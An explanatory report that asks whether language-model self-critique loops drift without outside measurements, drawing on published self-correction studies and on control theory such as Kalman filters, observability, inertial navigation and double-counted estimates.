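# Do AI self-critique loops drift without an outside reference? A comparison with feedback control

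## The self-critique loop and what drift would mean

In a self-critique loop, a large language model judges its own output, revises it based on that judgement, and repeats. Developers use these loops to improve answers, computer code and mathematical proofs without waiting for a person to check every version. In control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats and autopilots, an estimator is a procedure that keeps a running guess of a quantity it cannot observe directly. Its error can grow without limit if it never receives a measurement from outside. Whether the same risk applies to language models depends partly on how the loop works and partly on what counts as a measurement.

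*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes the full record of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, working on a word problem for schoolchildren. Terry eats two yogurts a day, a shop sells four for $5.00, and the question is how much Terry spends in 30 days. In the first step, the model receives the question and a line about the format of the answer. It correctly calculates that half a pack a day, at $5.00 a pack, comes to $2.50 a day, or $75 over 30 days.

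In the second step, the model receives all of this text again with one instruction added: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." Acting as the critic, the model describes a supposed mistake. A pack lasts two days, so Terry needs 15 packs for the month, but the critic multiplies 15 by $2.50, the price of a day's yogurt, instead of the price of a pack, and gets $37.50. The third step asks the model to improve the answer based on the problems found. Acting as the reviser, the model receives the question, the first answer and the critique, and gives $37.50 as the final answer. One critique and one revision make a round. A second round would start from $37.50 and take two more calls to the model.

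The same prompts also produced a success. In a problem about party bags, the model first answered $18 because it had made the deduction for absent guests twice, and a round of critique and revision corrected the answer to $24. In the critique, however, the model did not mention the double deduction and instead identified a figure given in the problem as the mistake. So a revision can be correct even when the diagnosis is wrong.

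Huang and colleagues call this arrangement intrinsic self-correction, because no feedback reaches the model from outside. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) use the same name, and they keep the three steps for their harder reasoning questions. Some of their prompts are more careful, though. For one set of reasoning questions, they tell the critic not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, whereas an instruction to "find problems" presupposes that there are some. The critic may report only specific errors of fact or logic, and is given the phrase "No errors found" to use when there are none. They then instruct the reviser to keep the original logic. For logic puzzles and word games, they combine the critic and the reviser in a single call.

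### Origins and present use

Two papers gave the loop its usual form. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model M as writer, critic and reviser. If x is the task, y_t the draft after t rounds and f_t the critique of that draft, a round consists of two calls (leaving out the fixed instructions and examples that go with each):

f_t = M(x, y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, f_0, …, y_t, f_t)

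The critic is given only the task and the current draft, while the reviser is given the whole history, which Madaan and colleagues included so that the model would not repeat old mistakes. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, at most four in their experiments, or when the critique contains a stop signal. A few months earlier, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had used critique and revision to make an assistant less harmful without human labels of harm. They gave a model a provocative request, such as for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite the answer without the harmful content. Every request went through four rounds of critique and revision, each guided by a principle drawn at random from a written list of sixteen.

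By December 2024 the pattern was common enough that Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a page of sample code for developers, recommended it for tasks with clear evaluation criteria. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Turing Agent* that mathematical agents increasingly work by repeatedly generating, critiquing and revising proofs. In Rethlas, one such system described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a generating agent writes a candidate proof, and a verifying agent returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and hints for repair. The two agents alternate until both lists are empty.

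### The loop as a feedback system

In a draft of their textbook on feedback, Åström and Murray (2006) say a modern controller senses what a system is doing, compares this with the desired behaviour, computes a correction and applies it. Their simplest example is the thermostat. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) applies this scheme to language models part by part, and the table adapts its version to a plain loop with a critic and a reviser.

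| Part | Heated room | Self-critique loop |
|---|---|---|
| Process (what the system controls) | The room and its heater | The draft, and the reviser that changes it |
| Sensor | The thermometer | The critic's judgement of the draft |
| Controller (turns a reading into an action) | The switch that compares the reading with the dial | The step from a list of faults to an instruction for rewriting |
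| Target | The temperature on the dial | The question, with any rules or principles in the prompt |
| Disturbance | Cold wind, an open door | Slips and misreadings that enter as the model writes |

The comparison with feedback control is loose in places. Wu and colleagues build the controller as a separate component, which sends one kind of repair instruction for an arithmetic error and another for a gap in the logic. The yogurt example has no such component, and the critic had already worked out the new figure before the reviser began. The critic, as the sensor, can read the whole draft but can only estimate how far it is from a good answer. More seriously, a thermometer and a heater usually fail for unrelated reasons, whereas here a single model serves as process, sensor and controller.

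### Two meanings of "reference signal"

Engineers call the target the "reference" or "setpoint". In that sense, a self-critique loop nearly always has a reference. Terry's question was in the model's input at all three steps, and the model kept working on that question.

The loop lacked any information that $75 was right. Such information would have been an outside measurement, which is information about the quality of the output whose errors do not come from the model. Examples include a test run of a program and the verdict of a proof checker or of a person with the answer key. A thermostat can lose its measurement and keep its setpoint. If someone removes the thermometer and lets the controller work from a calculation of how warm the room ought to be by now, the dial still shows 20 degrees, but no reading corrects the calculation. Wu and colleagues discuss both the setpoint and the measurement.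 Their setpoint is an error-free output, which they mark as "implicit", and their system lacks an outside measurement because it estimates the error "without access to a ground-truth reference".

Some targets help the critic more than others. "An error-free output" gives it almost nothing to compare the draft with. The logic puzzles that Stav and colleagues use give it far more, because the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. One example has 19 variables and 40 clauses, and the critic is prompted to go through the clauses one at a time. The model still does the checking itself and can misread a clause, so this isn't an outside measurement, but the critic's reading does carry information. A loop without outside measurements therefore may not be like a thermostat with no thermometer. It has a sensor, but experiments are needed to find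 out how good that sensor is.

This report also uses "outside" more strictly than much of the literature uses "external". *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, counts feedback from any other trained model as external. But a second model may have learned from much the same text as the first and may make the same mistakes, in which case its approval adds little. Starting a critic afresh does not make it an outside reference either. The verifier in Rethlas is given only the candidate proof and its references, so the generator's reasoning cannot distract it, but this does not change the verifier's training.

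Bolzano, a system for open mathematical problems, is a clear current example of a closed loop. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran language models as provers, a verifier and a summarizer, without web search, code execution or any other tools. They treat the output as candidate mathematics until a person or a formal system has checked it.

Many loops have outside measurements of some things but not others. Turing Agent translates published theorems and their proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's proof check is an outside measurement, but it doesn't test whether the formal statement still means what the mathematicians meant. Chen and colleagues point out that a translation can pass even if it changes an assumption or the range of a variable. Turing Agent uses a language model to review the meaning. Control engineers would call such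 a change in meaning an unobservable direction, a way for the true state to differ from the estimate without any measurement showing it.

### What the error can do

Drift, in the strict sense, is error that keeps growing as the loop runs. Suppose an observer with the answer key measured the error after each round. If it went 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and kept rising, that would be drift. If it went 5, 3, 2.2, 2 and then stayed at 2, the loop would have settled at a wrong value, which may be just as bad for the user but has a different explanation and remedy. The error might also alternate between 1 and 3, as the critic objects first to one version and then to the other, or fall towards zero, as the designer hoped. Åström and Murray warn that feedback, wrongly applied, can cause oscillation or even runaway behaviour, so none of the bad outcomes is unique to language models.

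Error cannot grow "without limit" when the measure is bounded. Accuracy on a set of school problems, for example, cannot fall below zero, so the nearest thing to drift there is accuracy that keeps falling each round until almost none is left. Longer outputs leave more room for errors to accumulate. A summary can lose another fact with each rewrite, and a collection of lemmas can gain another false one. Finding no drift in accuracy on short questions therefore doesn't rule it out for long documents.

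These outcomes are hard to tell apart from inside the loop. A fixed point is a text that the loop leaves unchanged, and it can be right or wrong. Self-Refine can stop on a signal in the model's own critique, and Rethlas stops when the verifier reports no further problems. Wu and colleagues stop the loop when a severity score changes by less than 0.05 between rounds. The score combines the agreement among five sampled answers, the model's stated confidence in each step, and the model's check that each step follows from the one before. A wrong answer that the model judges to be correct would pass all these tests.

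The same weakness affects the safeguard that Wu and colleagues borrow from control engineering. They call it overshoot when a correction damages correct content, and their system goes back to the previous version if the severity score rises by more than 0.1. But the model estimates that score itself. If it rates $37.50 as better than $75, the score falls and the system keeps the wrong answer. Cycles are easier to catch because the test only checks whether the current final answer matches the one from two rounds ago and differs from the last one, which doesn't require knowing which is right.

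### Changing the text and changing the model

The loops described so far change only a text. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, stay the same from round to round. Pan and colleagues call this post-hoc correction and contrast it with correction during training. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, between inference refinement and model optimization.

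The difference matters for drift because it determines where errors are stored. In a loop over text, an error stays in the draft and the conversation history and disappears when the conversation ends, so Terry's $37.50 doesn't affect the next question. Some systems keep errors longer. Bolzano carries three shared documents from round to round, and Zámečník and colleagues warn that once the verifier accepts a false lemma, it may spread through these documents as later agents repeat it with growing confidence. Even then, someone can delete the documents and start again with the same model.

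When developers train a model on outputs that a model has judged or revised, the critic's errors pass into the weights, where they can affect answers to questions that were never in the loop. If the retrained model also serves as the next critic, then in control terms the sensor has changed along with the process. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a process in which each round reuses earlier outputs to produce stronger training signals for the next. They see this reuse as the source of cumulative progress, but it would also pass on any error the critic had missed. Constitutional AI took a first step in this direction. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, covering about 183,000 requests, together with samples of helpful answers. The resulting model then wrote the pairs of answers that a model compared in the next stage of training.

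## Why an estimator without outside measurements drifts

Control engineers can calculate exactly when an estimator's error will grow without limit, as long as linear equations describe the system well enough. An estimator that loses its outside measurements drifts only if its error does not tend to fade on its own.

### Predicting and correcting

The calculation starts from the state of a system, which Kalman (1960), in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, defines as the shortest record of the past from which one can predict the future. For a car on a straight road, the state is its position and its velocity. A state-space model then consists of two equations:

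x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + v(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is a known input such as an engine's thrust, and y(t) is the measurement. (This x and y are unrelated to those in the Self-Refine equations.) The matrix A describes how the state changes without any input, B describes how the input affects the state, and C describes which parts of the state the sensor measures. The term w(t) stands for unpredicted disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and v(t) for sensor noise.

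In the same year Kalman published the best-known estimator, now called the Kalman filter, in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. Alongside its guess x̂ of the state, the filter stores P, the variance of the error in that guess, and it repeats two steps. For a state that consists of a single number, with B and C both equal to 1, the first step predicts:

x̂ₚ = a·x̂ + u

Pₚ = a²·P + q

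The prediction carries the old error forward, multiplied by a, and adds the uncertainty from new disturbances, whose variance is q. In the second step the filter corrects the prediction with the measurement y:

K = Pₚ / (Pₚ + r)

x̂ = x̂ₚ + K·(y − x̂ₚ)

P = (1 − K)·Pₚ

The sensor's noise has variance r. The gain K sets how far the guess moves towards the reading. K is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the sensor, and close to 0 in the opposite case. For a state with several variables, the numbers become matrices, but the two steps stay the same.

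Suppose a boat's crew estimates its distance from the dock, with a = 1, q = 1 and r = 4 (variances in square metres), and the last estimate had a variance of 3. From the engine setting, the crew predicts 100 m, with a variance of 3 + 1 = 4. A range finder reads 104 m. The prediction and the reading are equally uncertain, so K = 0.5, the new estimate is 102 m and its variance falls to 2. If the crew keeps predicting and measuring, the variance settles at about 1.56. If the range finder then breaks, the crew can only predict, and the variance rises by 1 at every step, to 2.56, 3.56, 4.56 and onward without limit.

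In the lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010), an estimator without the correction step is just "a simulation that runs in parallel with the system". Subtracting the simulation from the real system cancels the known inputs and leaves an equation for the error, e = x − x̂:

without correction: e(t+1) = A·e(t) + w(t)

with correction: e(t+1) = (A − L·C)·e(t) + w(t) − L·v(t)

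The equation with correction describes an observer, the kind of estimator that Luenberger (1971) presented as a way to reconstruct missing information about the state. The designer chooses the gain L directly, whereas the Kalman filter calculates its gain from the variances. Without correction, the designer has nothing to choose, because A is a property of the boat or the room.

### When the error grows and when it settles

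A single number is enough to show what A does to the error. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by a, adds the same bias b, and adds fresh noise of variance q:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b + noise

For the boat, b might be a steady current that the crew has left out of its calculation. If the error starts at zero, then after t steps

average error = b·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1))

variance = q·(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2t−2))

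With a = 1, every term in the brackets is 1, so the average error is t·b and the variance is t·q. With a below 1, the terms shrink, so the average error approaches b/(1 − a) and the variance approaches q/(1 − a²). For a = 0.9, these limits are 10b and about 5.3q. With a = 1.1, the terms grow, and both the average error and the variance increase exponentially.

| a | Average error after 4 steps | Average error after 50 steps | Variance after 50 steps | Settled variance with a sensor (r = 4q) |
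|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.4b | 9.9b | 5.3q | 1.4q |
| 1 | 4b | 50b | 50q | 1.6q |
| 1.1 | 4.6b | 1,164b | about 65,600q | 1.8q |

The last column shows results for the Kalman filter on the same systems with a measurement at every step. The sensor makes a modest difference when a = 0.9 and an enormous one when a = 1.1. It also keeps the average error to roughly 1.5b in every row, if the sensor itself is unbiased.

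With a = 1, noise produces drift even without bias. Positive and negative errors are equally likely, but their running total wanders, and its typical size is the square root of t·q. The error from bias grows faster and eventually dominates. If b = 0.1 and q = 1, bias and noise each contribute about 10 after 100 steps, but after 400 steps bias contributes 40 and noise only about 20.

In a heated room, *a* is below 1. Suppose the room loses a tenth of its excess warmth over the outdoor air at each step, and a controller without a thermometer starts its calculation 5 degrees too high. The calculation then overstates the room's heat loss, so the error shrinks to 4.5 degrees, then 4.05, without any reading to correct it. If an unrecorded draught removes 0.1 degrees per step, the calculation settles 1 degree too high. In a bacterial colony that grows by a tenth each hour, *a* is 1.1. If a biologist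 miscounts the colony by 100 cells and then calculates its size without counting again, the error grows to 110 cells after one hour and 121 after two.

Kalman and Bucy (1961), in *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*, worked out the same balance for systems that change continuously. For a single-number state the variance p of the filter's error obeys

dp/dt = 2f·p + q − p²/r

where f is negative if errors fade, zero if they persist and positive if they grow. The measurement enters only through the last term. With that term, p settles at r·(f + √(f² + q/r)) whatever the sign of f, so the filter can follow even an unstable system with bounded error. Without the term, p settles only if f is negative.

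However, damping can be too slow to help much. The MIT notes include a simulation of a two-variable system in which the slowest part of the error fades at a rate of 0.18 per unit of time, so about half of it remains after four units without correction. With a gain that raises the error's two decay rates to 3 and 4, practically no error remains after the same time.

An estimator may also fail to use a working sensor. The MIT lecturer describes the choice in estimation as "which do you trust more: your measurements or your model". Kalman and Bucy consider a particle that leaves a known point at a fixed but unknown velocity. Nothing disturbs it afterwards, and a noisy sensor measures its position. The filter's gains shrink towards zero because, under those assumptions, each new reading adds less information. If something did push the particle late in the run, the estimate would hardly respond.

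For a self-critique loop, a would be the share of an existing error that survives a round, and it may not stay constant. Even if it did, it would be hard to estimate from short runs. Madaan and colleagues ran Self-Refine for at most four rounds, and after four steps the average error is 3.4b with a = 0.9 and 4.6b with a = 1.1. An experiment that short could easily fail to distinguish an error that will level off from one that will grow without limit.

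### Observability and detectability

Most systems have several state variables, and the sensors measure only some of them. In Kalman's definition, a quantity is observable if noise-free measurements over a finite time are enough to determine its exact value. A system is completely observable if every state variable and every weighted sum of them is observable. When a state variable is not observable, Kalman writes, "this aspect of the plant's behaviour cannot be inferred from the measurements", where the plant is the system under control.

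Kalman and Bucy give a convenient way to check whether a system with constant matrices is completely observable. In the notation used here, the observability matrix stacks C, CA, CA² and so on up to CA^(n−1), where n is the number of state variables. C describes how the present state affects the current reading, CA describes how it affects the next reading, and so on. The system is completely observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent.

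Take the car, with its position and velocity as the state and one second per step. Writing matrices row by row, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 1; 0 1]

The first row adds the velocity to the old position, and the second keeps the velocity as it was. A speedometer measures velocity only, so C = [0 1]. Multiplying gives CA = [0 1] as well, and the observability matrix is

[0 1; 0 1]

The observability matrix has two identical rows, so its rank is 1, not 2. Its first column contains only zeros, so a change in position alone never changes a reading, which makes position the unobservable direction. For example, two cars travelling a kilometre apart at the same speed always produce identical speedometer readings.

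Velocity measurements alone can't determine the starting position, but a sensor that measures only position is enough to determine both position and velocity. In that case, C = [1 0] and CA = [1 1]. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2. Subtracting two positions measured one second apart gives the velocity.

The driver could still estimate position by adding up the speedometer's readings. The error in position would then follow the recursion with a = 1, because each second adds the speedometer's latest error and nothing removes the earlier ones. A speedometer that reads 0.1 m/s too low puts the estimate 360 m behind after an hour. One of Kalman and Bucy's examples has the same structure, with random disturbances acting on the velocity and noise in its measurement. They find that its variance equations have no equilibrium. Solving these equations shows that the variance of the velocity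 error approaches a constant, while the variance of the position error eventually rises by r every second.

An unobservable error matters less if it dies out unaided. Engineers call a system detectable when this is true of every unobservable direction. Suppose a house has two rooms with perfect insulation between them, each losing a tenth of its excess warmth per step, and a thermometer only in the first:

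A = [0.9 0; 0 0.9], C = [1 0], CA = [0.9 0]

The rank is again 1, and the temperature of the second room is unobservable. But an error in its estimated temperature shrinks by a tenth at each step, so the system is detectable. The error settles at the values for a = 0.9 in the table. If the dividing wall leaks heat, the second room affects the first, and one thermometer is enough to estimate both temperatures. With A = [0.8 0.1; 0.1 0.8], for example, CA is [0.8 0.1], so the rank is 2.

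Kalman and Bucy proved that the error variance reaches a steady state if the system is stable or if it is completely observable. Detectability extends this to mixed systems, in which the measurements correct some errors and the rest fade by themselves. However, according to lecture notes from Purdue University, a designer can make the errors in Luenberger's observer decay at any chosen rates if and only if the system is observable. In the two insulated rooms, no choice of gain makes the error in the second room fade faster.

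A critic that checks only whether each line of a proof follows from the one before has a gap much like the speedometer's, because it will pass a valid proof whose first line misstates the problem. The error might still disappear if the reviser rereads the question in each round, since the question remains in the prompt, and the loop would then resemble the second room more than the car. The rank test can't be applied here because nobody has the matrices A and C for a language model revising a text, so only experiments can show which errors persist.

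### Dead reckoning and inertial navigation

Sailors long found their position by dead reckoning. They started from a known point and calculated their movement from speed, heading and time. An inertial navigation system automates this, using accelerometers to measure acceleration and gyroscopes to measure rotation. A computer uses these readings to add up acceleration to get velocity, then velocity to get position. The system needs an outside source for its starting position and velocity, but can then run without outside measurements.

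Suppose an accelerometer always reads too high by b = 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. The estimator sums acceleration to get velocity and sums velocity to get position, so the velocity error grows as b·t and the position error as ½·b·t². After 60 seconds, the velocity is off by 0.06 m/s and the position by 1.8 m. After 600 seconds, the velocity error is ten times as large, at 0.6 m/s, and the position error is a hundred times as large, at 180 m.

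Errors in orientation enter the same sum. The computer has to subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings, and if its estimate of the vehicle's tilt is wrong by six thousandths of a degree, the remaining gravity looks like a horizontal acceleration of 0.001 m/s². An outside measurement of orientation can reduce this error. In *An introduction to inertial navigation*, Woodman (2007) describes a system with an average position error of over 150 m after 60 seconds. Adding magnetometers, which measure direction relative to the Earth's magnetic field, reduced the error to around 5 m. Position remained unobservable because magnetometers do not measure it, but they slowed the drift by reducing orientation error, one source of the drift.

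Over longer times ½·b·t² greatly overstates the horizontal error of a vehicle near the Earth's surface. "Down" points in a different direction at each place, and the computer works out that direction from its own estimate of position. If the estimate is wrong by a distance e, the calculated vertical tilts by an angle of e/R, where R is the Earth's radius. A small part of gravity then appears in the calculation as a horizontal acceleration that pushes the estimate back:

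d²e/dt² = b − (g/R)·e

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. The same equation describes a weight on a spring under a constant push, and its solution is an oscillation:

e(t) = (b·R/g)·(1 − cos(2πt/T)), with T = 2π·√(R/g)

Engineers call this the Schuler oscillation, and its period T is about 84 minutes. With b = 0.001 m/s², the error after 600 seconds is 172 m, close to the simple formula's 180 m. The error peaks at about 1,300 m after 42 minutes, compared with 3,200 m from the simple formula. After 84 minutes it is back near zero, while the simple formula gives almost 13 km.

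Even with no outside measurement, an accelerometer bias by itself makes the horizontal error oscillate rather than grow forever. But nothing damps the oscillation, and random noise gradually makes it larger. A constant gyroscope bias also keeps tilting the calculated vertical. In the simplest version of the model, a gyroscope bias of 0.01 degrees per hour moves the position estimate by about 1.1 km per hour on average.

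Height behaves like the system with a = 1.1. Gravity weakens with altitude, so if the estimated height is too great, the computer subtracts too little gravity. The remainder looks like an upward acceleration and raises the estimate further. An initial error of 1 m becomes roughly 280 m within an hour. Designers often add a barometric altimeter, which gives an outside measurement of height from air pressure.

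A satellite fix supplies the missing measurement of horizontal position. Suppose that a fix with a typical error of 5 m arrives after 600 seconds, when the filter expects its own estimate to be wrong by about 180 m. The gain is 180²/(180² + 5²), or 0.999, and the estimate moves almost all the way to the fix. If the computer replaced only the position, the velocity error of 0.6 m/s would remain, and over the next minute it would put the estimate 36 m out again. The Kalman filter also stores how errors in position and velocity vary together, so it can correct both from a measurement of position alone. Engineers can even include the accelerometer's bias as a third state variable:

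A = [1 1 ½; 0 1 1; 0 0 1], C = [1 0 0]

The observability matrix then has rank 3. Without noise, three fixes are enough to determine the position, the velocity and the bias that caused the drift.

Modern navigation systems combine inertial sensors with satellite positioning in this way, according to *An Introduction to Inertial Navigation From the Perspective of State Estimation*. Vehicles underwater or underground cannot receive satellite signals, so they must rely on inertial navigation. Elsewhere, an adversary can jam the satellite signal or replace it with a false one. Jamming leaves the estimator to drift as before, but a false signal can do more damage because an estimator with a gain of 0.999 follows a false fix as closely as a genuine one.

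## Feedback through a biased sensor or the estimator's own output

A self-critique loop gets a reading in every round, unlike a boat's crew with a broken range finder, who can only predict. That reading comes from the model that wrote the draft. Control theory has results for controllers with a biased sensor and for estimators that take in their own output, and the predicted failures are rather different in the two cases.

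### A sensor that reads too high

Many controllers use integral action, which means that the controller keeps adjusting its output for as long as the reading differs from the target. If r is the target, y the reading and u the heater setting, then

u(t+1) = u(t) + k·(r − y(t))

The setting stops changing only when y equals r. If the thermometer reads s degrees too high, then y = x + s, where x is the true temperature, so the room settles at x = r − s.

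Suppose the dial is at 20 degrees, the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, k is 0.5, and each unit of heater setting warms the room by one degree before the next reading. If the room starts at a true 16 degrees, it warms to 17, 17.5 and 17.75, and approaches 18, where the thermometer reads 20. If a cold wind then cools the room by 3 degrees, the controller brings it back to 18, which is still 2 degrees below the dial setting because of the sensor's error.

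A stronger controller does not help. Take one without integral action, u = k·(r − y), and let d be what the room's temperature would be without the heater. At rest,

x = (k·(r − s) + d) / (1 + k)

With k = 9, a tenth of any change in d and nine tenths of the sensor's error reach the room. Raising k reduces the effect of d but increases the effect of the sensor's error.

If s is constant, the true error is constant too, which is not drift however large the error is, but if s wanders, the true error wanders with it. Suppose the thermometer's error changes by a random 0.1 degrees or so at each step (a variance of 0.01). With integral action and k = 0.5, the reading stays within about 0.12 degrees of the dial, because the controller corrects each new discrepancy. After 400 steps, though, the thermometer's error is typically 2 degrees, and the room is wrong by the same amount, which someone watching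 only the readings could not detect.

A stuck sensor does more harm. If the thermometer always shows 19 and the dial is at 20, integral action adds half a degree at every step until the heater reaches its maximum. Similarly, a critic that reports a fault in every draft would keep the reviser changing a text that needed no change.

The sensor's error can also depend on what it measures. Suppose a critic overrates long answers, and extra length makes the answers worse. Revisions that raise the critic's score then lower the true quality, so the feedback pushes in the wrong direction and the error can grow every round. So s can change even when the critic's weights are fixed, because the draft still changes.

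Engineers can sometimes find a bias without a second sensor. Suppose it is 0 degrees outdoors, the heater is off, and the room's temperature is known to fall by a tenth at each step. The thermometer reads 12, then 11, then 10.1. The first drop of 1 degree is a tenth of the true starting temperature, so the room started at 10 degrees and the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high. A trusted law of cooling replaces the outside measurement. Nobody has a comparable law for how the quality of a text changes between rounds of self-critique.

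### Counting the same information twice

An estimator can also go wrong by treating its own estimate as an independent measurement. If a Kalman filter takes its own estimate, which has variance 1, as a measurement with variance 1, the gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The estimate doesn't move, because the "measurement" equals it, but the formula P = (1 − K)·Pₚ still halves the calculated variance. A second copy reduces it to 1/3, and after n copies it is 1/(n + 1).

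| Copies counted | Calculated variance | Actual variance | Gain for the next genuine measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last column shows the damage. Suppose the estimate is 3 units too high and an accurate reading of variance 1 arrives. Without copies, the filter moves the estimate by 1.5 units. After 99 copies, it moves the estimate by 0.03 units and would need 100 genuine readings to remove half the error.

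With continuing disturbances, the same mistake produces drift. The boat's calculated variance settled at 1.56 square metres with a working range finder. If a fault makes the display repeat the crew's predicted distance, the calculated variance still settles at 1.56, because the formulas for P and K do not use the readings. The actual variance rises by 1 at every step, just as it did with no range finder. After 50 steps the typical error is about 7 m, while the filter's calculated value is still 1.25 m.

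A careful crew might notice that the readings agree with the predictions too well. In a sound filter, the squared difference between reading and prediction, divided by the variance the filter expects for it, averages 1. On the faulty display, this ratio is 0. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends monitoring the ratio and treating a persistent deviation as a sign of an overlooked correlation, timing error or noise.

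The check fails if the copies are noisy. For the boat, the filter expects differences with a variance of 6.56. If the display shows the crew's prediction plus random scatter of exactly that variance, the ratio averages 1 and the check passes. The scatter also enters the estimate, so the actual variance rises by 2 per step instead of 1. A language model's critiques scatter in a similar way when the model samples its words at random, so disagreement between draft and critique does not prove that the critique is independent. A stricter check divides the squared error of the estimate by its calculated variance, but it requires the true state and therefore outside information.

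Two estimators that exchange estimates can become overconfident faster than one that reuses its own output. *State Estimation* (2026) gives an example, which it compares to the way a rumour becomes "true". Estimators A and B begin with the same estimate and take turns sending each other their current version, which the receiver fuses with its own as if the two were independent. The calculated variance falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/8 and 1/13 of its original value over the first five rounds. Each fusion adds together the information the two estimators supposedly hold, so the denominators are Fibonacci numbers, and the fraction reaches 1/144 by the tenth round. The actual variance never changes, because the only real data are those in the first estimate.

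Most cases lie between a perfect copy and an independent measurement. If n estimates each have variance 1 and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, their average has variance

(1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / n

For two estimates this is 0.5 when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses these two cases to show why a fused variance of 0.5 is unjustified when the estimates are copies. With ρ = 0.5, ten estimates give 0.55, and adding more cannot bring the variance below 0.5. A model's second attempt at a sum has some value because it may catch an arithmetic slip, but it doesn't correct a misreading of the question that the model repeats. For real critics, ρ has to be measured by experiment, and some experiments have found that models overrate their own revisions.

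*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) lists three sources of correlation between estimates. Two estimators may have shared information, their sensors may have disturbed each other, or the same random disturbance may have acted on the target they both track. The last source correlates estimates even when the estimators have never communicated. In the paper's simulation, a car and a truck each track a white van as it approaches a junction, and exchange estimates. Fusion that ignores the correlations works well at first. As double counting builds up, the calculated variance becomes too small, new measurements have too little effect, and the estimated path overshoots the van's left turn.

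The usual remedy is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann proposed in 1997 for estimates whose correlation is unknown. Ordinary fusion adds the inverse variances of two estimates. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them instead:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

where the designer or an optimiser picks ω between 0 and 1. The fused estimate is x̂ = P·(ω·x̂₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)·x̂₂/P₂). If P₁ = P₂ = 1, then P = 1 for any ω, so an estimator that received 99 copies of its own output would still calculate a variance of 1.

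When each estimate is a single number, a short argument shows that P is never smaller than the actual variance. The standard deviation of the combined error is largest when the two errors are perfectly correlated, and it then equals P·(ω/√P₁ + (1 − ω)/√P₂). The square of a weighted average never exceeds the weighted average of the squares, so the actual variance is at most P²·(ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂), which equals P. Forsling and colleagues give the proof for matrices.

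This safety limits what fusion can gain. For single numbers, the best choice of ω keeps the more certain estimate and discards the other. Fusion helps only when each estimate is more certain than the other in some direction. Suppose one has variances of 1 and 9 in two directions and the other has 9 and 1. With ω = 0.5, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, while fusion that assumes independence gives 0.9. By analogy, agreement between two equally skilled critics with unknown correlation should not raise confidence much, but a critic that is good at algebra could usefully work with one that is good at reading the question. Covariance intersection also assumes that P₁ and P₂ don't understate the estimates' errors, so it can't correct for a critic that is already overconfident.

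### False certainty about heading

Camera-based navigation can produce false information even when every reading comes from a genuine sensor. A visual-inertial system uses a camera, accelerometers and gyroscopes to estimate its own motion and the positions of landmarks in the images. Moving the whole scene and the vehicle's path ten metres east, or turning both about a vertical axis, would not change any of the readings. Global position in all three dimensions and heading are therefore unobservable. Tilt is observable because the accelerometers respond to gravity.

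The calculated uncertainty in heading should never fall below its starting value, but in standard filters it does. Huang (2019), in the review *Visual-Inertial Navigation*, explains that these filters' equations have three unobservable directions instead of four, so the filter gains "non-existent information" about heading. Researchers first noticed the problem when a robot's calculated uncertainty in heading kept shrinking while the robot stood still and repeatedly measured the relative position of a new landmark.

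The cause is linearisation. The Kalman filter needs a fixed matrix C, but a camera's measurements are a nonlinear function of the state. The extended Kalman filter, the standard version for such systems, replaces that function with its tangent at the current estimate. When the estimate changes, so do the tangent and the direction that the filter treats as unobservable.

A beacon on a flat plain gives a simple example. A sensor at the origin measures only the distance to the beacon, with a variance of 1 square metre, so it provides no information about the beacon's bearing. When the estimated position is (10, 0), a small sideways move barely changes the distance, so C = [1 0] and the sideways direction is correctly unobservable. If the errors in the two coordinates are correlated, a correction can move the estimate to a bearing of 0.1 radians, where C = [0.995 0.100]. Stacked together, the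 two rows have rank 2, as if the sensor could determine both coordinates.

From these two readings, the filter calculates a seemingly harmless sideways variance of about 200 square metres. But if the estimate keeps moving between the same two bearings, 100 such pairs reduce the variance to 2 square metres, and all of that certainty is spurious.

Tian, He and Hao (2025), in *Unobservable Subspace Evolution and Alignment for Consistent Visual–Inertial Navigation*, trace the same process through the full filter. Before a correction, the filter has the right four unobservable directions, calculated at the current estimate. The correction moves the estimate but leaves the four directions as they were. At the next correction, the filter calculates new tangents at the new estimate. These respond slightly to a change along the old heading direction, so the filter adds information there, and only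 three unobservable directions remain. Prediction steps between corrections neither cause the mismatch nor undo it. The three position directions remain unobservable because a shift of the whole scene takes the same form at any estimate.
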